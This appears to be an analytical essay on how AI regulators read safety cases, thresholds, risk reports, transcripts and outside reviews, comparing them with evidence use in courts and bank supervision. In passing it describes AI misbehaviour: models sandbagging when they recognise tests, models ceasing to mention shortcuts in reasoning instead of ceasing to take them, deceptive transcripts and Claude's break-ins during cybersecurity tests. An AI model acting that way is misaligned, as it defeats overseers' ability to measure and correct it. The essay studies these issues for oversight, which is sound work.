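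The developer's thresholds could be the most useful of these documents, because the company writes them before it sees the results. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

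Companies can also change a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then revised its framework, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new threshold. Google DeepMind said the revision better reflected real-world harm, and the company kept its safeguards in place. That may be a good reason, but an official who sees only "not reached" can't tell whether the model is less dangerous or the threshold is higher.

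### Who receives the documents and who decides

As of December 2026, a developer doesn't need an official's approval to release an advanced AI model in the EU, the UK or the United States. The company decides. Google's internal process approved the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, for example. Most of the public bodies involved receive documents, and only some can act on them:

| Body | What it receives | What it can do |
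|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents, plus other documents on request | Test a model, order changes, restrict its sale and fine the developer |
| State of California | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use; frameworks are public | Seek fines |
| State of New York, from January 2027 | Incident reports; frameworks are public | Seek fines |
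| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever access and information developers agree to give | Test models and advise |
| US federal government | Early access to some models, given voluntarily | Test models and advise |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Companies that sign the code give the AI Office a safety framework, which must include a description of who is responsible for risk within the company, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the Commission's DG CNECT. They normally also send a report on each model by the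 time it goes on the market.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model. A model stays on sale unless the EU decides against it.

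The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, so its officials, unlike a judge, can have someone rerun an evaluation.

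California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promised only to "consider" a pause, it would be hard to prove that it had broken that promise. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

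The UK AI Security Institute has helped develop safety cases for AI, but it tests models by agreement with developers and can't stop a release. Federal testing in the United States is also voluntary. The Hindustan Times article *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that Google gave the government early access to Argon under such an arrangement.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

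Whether a regulator only receives a safety case or must approve it matters most when the evidence is unclear. An official who is 60% sure that a model is acceptably safe would have to leave it on sale if the rules require proof that it is dangerous, but would have to refuse approval if the rules require 95% confidence that it is safe. An official who has to justify stepping in may need an alarming transcript or incident report to do so, and without one a weak evaluation may go unchallenged. If the developer needs approval, gaps in the evaluation can be enough to delay the release.

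Neither arrangement guarantees that the person deciding has understood the file. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that decision-makers are under growing time pressure and that AI now produces some of the documents, so a coherent safety case is weaker evidence than before that anyone understands the system. The paper proposes that decision-makers write down what they do and don't understand, and be tested on whether they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would change it. The researchers have devised such tests but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

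## Whether the findings carry over to AI regulators

No published study appears to have tested how officials read AI safety cases or evaluation results, or how they weigh them against an internal memo. The closest studies address other questions. *Regulating AI* (2026) analyses reports by committees that American states set up to consider AI policy. These committees discussed risks and benefits in general. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which a regulator chooses each month among steps such as publishing an advisory, ordering an audit and imposing a fine. Fixed rules or a language model determine the regulator's choices, so the simulation can't show how a person would read the evidence.

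Anyone who wants to apply the evidence from mergers, juries and banks to AI therefore has to ask how similar the conditions are.

### Only one side's analysis

In a merger trial, both sides can hire economists, and a judge who can't choose between them may fall back on simpler evidence. An AI regulator may see only the developer's analysis, with no opposing model to cancel it out. Officials are then less likely to give statistics too little weight, but they may give them too much. German bank supervisors, who also relied on analysis from one side, accepted estimates of default that were almost a third too low.

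Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing opposition. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of two risk reports by Anthropic, which develops Claude. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, then wrote an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. A review like this could leave an official with one better analysis instead of two that conflict, whereas an opposing economist has little reason to help the other side repair its model.

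The second report came out in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument about misalignment, which means a model acting on goals its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read an internal version, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

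An official who had only the public version would probably have rated the monitoring more highly. Concrete examples are simple evidence, and their influence here was apparently justified. The reviewers could also compare the examples with a long argument, while a juror looking at a single email may not have one.

METR then spent about eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group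 says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check.

If the data are redacted, officials can't have someone repeat the analysis. They have only an expert's readable conclusion and must decide whether to trust the expert. In the Blue Bus experiments, mock jurors were much more willing to act on an official's stated belief than on the tyre match alone. Redaction might therefore make a conclusion more persuasive even though it gives readers less reason to accept it.

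### Technical staff and repeated dealing

METR's work at Anthropic includes a small example of trained readers weighing both simple and statistical evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. An index of test results that Anthropic uses gave a figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), close to METR's own estimate.

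A busy official reading alone might well have remembered the 12. METR's researchers are not officials, but a regulator would want to hire people like them, so the example is a reason not to expect the asymmetry in a well-staffed agency.

Technical staff can also notice when a simple number measures the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises Anthropic's advice on designing safety tests, which uses refusal rates as an example. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave a person in crisis without help. Like a market share, a refusal rate is easy to read, but its meaning depends on an earlier choice about what to count. Anthropic also warned that scores can change when testers rearrange the answer options or replace multiple-choice questions with open ones.

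Despite their expertise, German bank supervisors could see that the banks' models ranked borrowers well but missed that the estimates were too low overall. Tests of AI models may have a similar flaw. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison of test results and real use for models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers, who might have expected better behaviour under test. But models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Such a test can help an official choose the safer of two models but still give a wrong estimate of how often either one will misbehave.

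Officials who deal with the same company repeatedly have a way to find this kind of error. A judge rarely checks what happened to prices years after a merger. A regulator that receives several models a year from the same developer could compare the failure rates in each safety case with the incidents that followed, and learn how far to trust the company's numbers and written claims. This works only for failures that happen often enough to measure.

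Repeated dealing also requires the developer to keep cooperating. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises the concern that publishing criticism could discourage companies from sharing safety cases at all. Repeated dealing should help a regulator use statistics well if it can demand records by law. A regulator that relies on voluntary access will have to work with whatever mix of documents and statistics the company chooses to share.

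### Burden of proof and harm that has not happened

The burden of proof gives officials a reason to favour documents mainly when they must justify an intervention. If the burden falls on the developer instead, officials can refuse approval because of a gap in the statistics, so they have less use for a damaging document.

The size of the possible harm also matters. If an official thinks that allowing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one, they should delay any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. An internal message with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a 0.5% chance of danger to about 2%, which is enough to change the decision. The same increase would not change the outcome of a civil trial, where the threshold is 50%.

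So an official who delays a release because of one worrying message isn't necessarily overrating it. But a test result with a likelihood ratio of 4 should have the same effect, and the official would show the asymmetry by treating the two differently.

The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so nobody can compare forecasts of them with outcomes, as researchers did with German loans. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of measuring the risk of losing control of AI "nascent" and notes that it has no settled methods. Officials therefore have good reason to discount a developer's forecast of catastrophic risk. They have as much reason to discount an employee's memo that predicts a catastrophe, because its author has no track record of such predictions either. Incident reports describe events that have already happened, so on this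 count they deserve more weight than statistical forecasts or written predictions.

### Who writes the documents

A hot document in a merger case, such as an executive's email, hurts the company that wrote it and usually predates the dispute. A judge who overrates it is therefore too hard on the company. The main readable document in an AI regulator's file is the safety case or risk report. The developer writes it for the decision, to argue that the model is safe enough, so an official who relies on it too heavily could be too lenient.

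The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, consists of eight main claims in fairly plain words. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If an official takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and that nothing stops it from causing a catastrophe is at most 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If a colleague takes them to mean 1% and 75%, the limit is 0.25%, an eighth as much. Both would find the wording clear and might not realise that they disagreed.

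The report also lists weaknesses in its own argument. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes one of them, which is that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe and could deliberately underperform to face less monitoring. Such an admission deserves more weight than a reassurance from the same author, as does an economist's finding that hurts the client. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as independent.

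A company's internal records may differ from what it publishes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments should trust companies' expertise but have third parties verify their claims. It uses the example of the energy industry, which documented the risks of climate change internally. AI regulators have the same reason to want internal records. But if a company's candid risk analyses may later be used to punish it, the company has a reason to write fewer of them.

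David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and said that the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson's report on OpenAI's Astra model was already full of warnings for readers able to recognise them. Officials can understand a resignation much more easily than a long technical report, but they can't tell from a resignation which results in the report are wrong.

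Transcripts raise a different problem, because the model writes its own reasoning and training can change what it writes. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might stop taking shortcuts or only stop mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning couldn't tell which had happened.

If the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, and before the penalty its reasoning omitted 10% of those it took, then reasoning that mentioned no shortcuts had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1, or 10, in favour of honest work. If it omits 40% after the penalty, the ratio falls to 1/0.4, or 2.5. A clean file is similarly weaker evidence of good conduct when lawyers have taught managers what not to put in emails.

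### How many runs produced the transcript?

A transcript of a model deceiving its user is the closest thing in an AI file to a hot document, and like an email it may be the worst of a very large number. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model does something alarming once in 10,000 runs or once in 1,000, and the file contains one example:

| Runs that testers searched | Chance of at least one example at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio for the higher rate |
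|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 30,000 | 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 |

If the official starts at even odds, finding at least one example raises the probability of the higher rate to about 91% if the testers searched 100 runs, but to only 51% if they searched 30,000. The transcript would be identical in both cases, so the official can't tell how much it should matter without knowing how many runs were searched. The number of examples would help far more than a single transcript, since 30,000 runs should produce about three at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one.

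Even the number of runs can mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for incidents like Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests and found four. It found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding any more cases as serious.

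Three cases in 141,000 is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower. The first rate is better evidence of what Claude does when it has the opportunity. About 98% of the transcripts in the wider search showed no sign of internet access, so including them lowers the rate without showing that the models behave well when they could do harm. The wider search helped show whether Anthropic had overlooked other incidents, although it depended on Claude to recognise them.

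Neither rate applies directly to a released model. The tested models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, and the four misconfigured tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. One partner had built all four tests, so the four cases are closer to one shared fault than to four independent failures.

### Is the asymmetry likely among AI officials?

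Officials who work under time pressure have many reasons to rely on evidence that is easy to read. The August risk report is 186 pages long, while a striking transcript can be read in a minute. Mock jurors often missed serious flaws in a study's design, and policymakers paid too little attention to how precise a result was. There are also no settled methods for measuring the most serious risks, so an official can find a defensible reason to dismiss almost any evaluation, which is harder to do with an incident report.

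However, the officials most likely to read safety cases closely have technical colleagues, and they often have no rival analysis to use as an excuse for ignoring the developer's. Many evaluation results are also simple rates. An official who distrusts complex models might accept "3 failures in 1,000 trials" too readily, because the figure doesn't show the difficult assumptions behind it.

Measurements of a model's behaviour affect decisions inside companies. OpenAI, for example, tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them when deciding whether to continue or change a run. But these decision-makers work for the developer and can easily consult its experts, so their choices are weak evidence of how an official would interpret the same results.

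Whether AI regulators overrate statistics or documents probably depends on the kind of office. An agency with specialists and the power to demand data seems more likely to repeat the bank supervisors' error by trusting a developer's numbers too much. A minister or a small team that reads mostly summaries is more likely to overrate documents, and a reassuring summary could mislead them as easily as an alarming transcript.

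### Independent review

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence and staff for such a role, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. KSL notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models.

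Gyges is right that METR has less power than a bank supervisor, but power alone would not solve the problem. The German supervisors missed the bias even though they could refuse to approve a model. METR found weaknesses in two reports without any legal authority. A regulator could hire the reviewers itself and use its legal powers to get them the data.

The company's control over publication is a more specific weakness. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed, which is reassuring about that review. But if a company can block reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than reviews overall, and an official can't correct for this without knowing how many the company blocked.

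Cotra objects more basically that reviewers can't properly audit a safety claim until companies make claims precise enough to prove false. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop standards, instead of leaving everyone to rely on opaque judgement. Publication would also let rival experts challenge the analysis, as they do in a merger trial. McCandlish answers that publishing some of the evidence would help others build powerful AI faster. Giving a regulator confidential access would avoid some of this conflict, though the public would still have to trust the regulator's conclusions.

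### Thresholds set in advance

Bank regulators guard against persuasive models by setting limits that apply regardless of a model's results. An AI regulator could similarly decide, before any tests, which results would stop a release, so that a dramatic transcript or a well-written summary could not change what counts as passing. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of danger with a required level of protection. For example, if an AI model solves more than five of eleven awareness challenges, a rule might require the developer's monitoring to catch at least 95% of planted attacks.

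Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rule that automatically required action at the threshold might therefore have applied to models that both METR and Anthropic considered low-risk. Early warnings may be meant to work this way, but such a result also gives a company an argument for changing the threshold.

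Anthropic's August report included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such a change can be justified when knowledge improves, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They also found that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat if the company keeps no log of changes. A regulator that set the thresholds itself would remove this doubt. Developers could still train models to do well on the particular tests, so the regulator would need to keep some tests secret or replace them often.

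### Testing the decision-maker

Barrett and colleagues propose a personal understanding statement, which concerns the official rather than the evidence. It is a small safety case whose top claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make a particular decision. That understanding covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each of these four, the decision-maker must show they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which makes twenty abilities to test.

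The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of advanced AI. They found that writing the material improved the safety argument itself. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that they are practical or measure understanding.

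Such a test could identify an official who has only read the summary. If an official understands the evaluation and is told that most of the trials behind a result with no failures repeated the same few scenarios, they should see that the upper bound on the failure rate rises. This is harder to pass than a check of whether the official has read the file or feels confident about it.

But an official could pass all twenty tests and still give one transcript too much weight. The econometrics course in Pakistan changed which evidence officials valued, but in another experiment researchers were not clearly better than officials at allowing for precision. To test whether completing a statement improves judgement as well as understanding, researchers could give officials the same safety case and the same alarming transcript, telling some that the transcript came from 100 runs and others that it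 came from 30,000. Officials who weigh the transcript correctly should react much more strongly when told it came from 100 runs. If completing a statement improves judgement, this difference in reaction should be larger among officials who have completed one.
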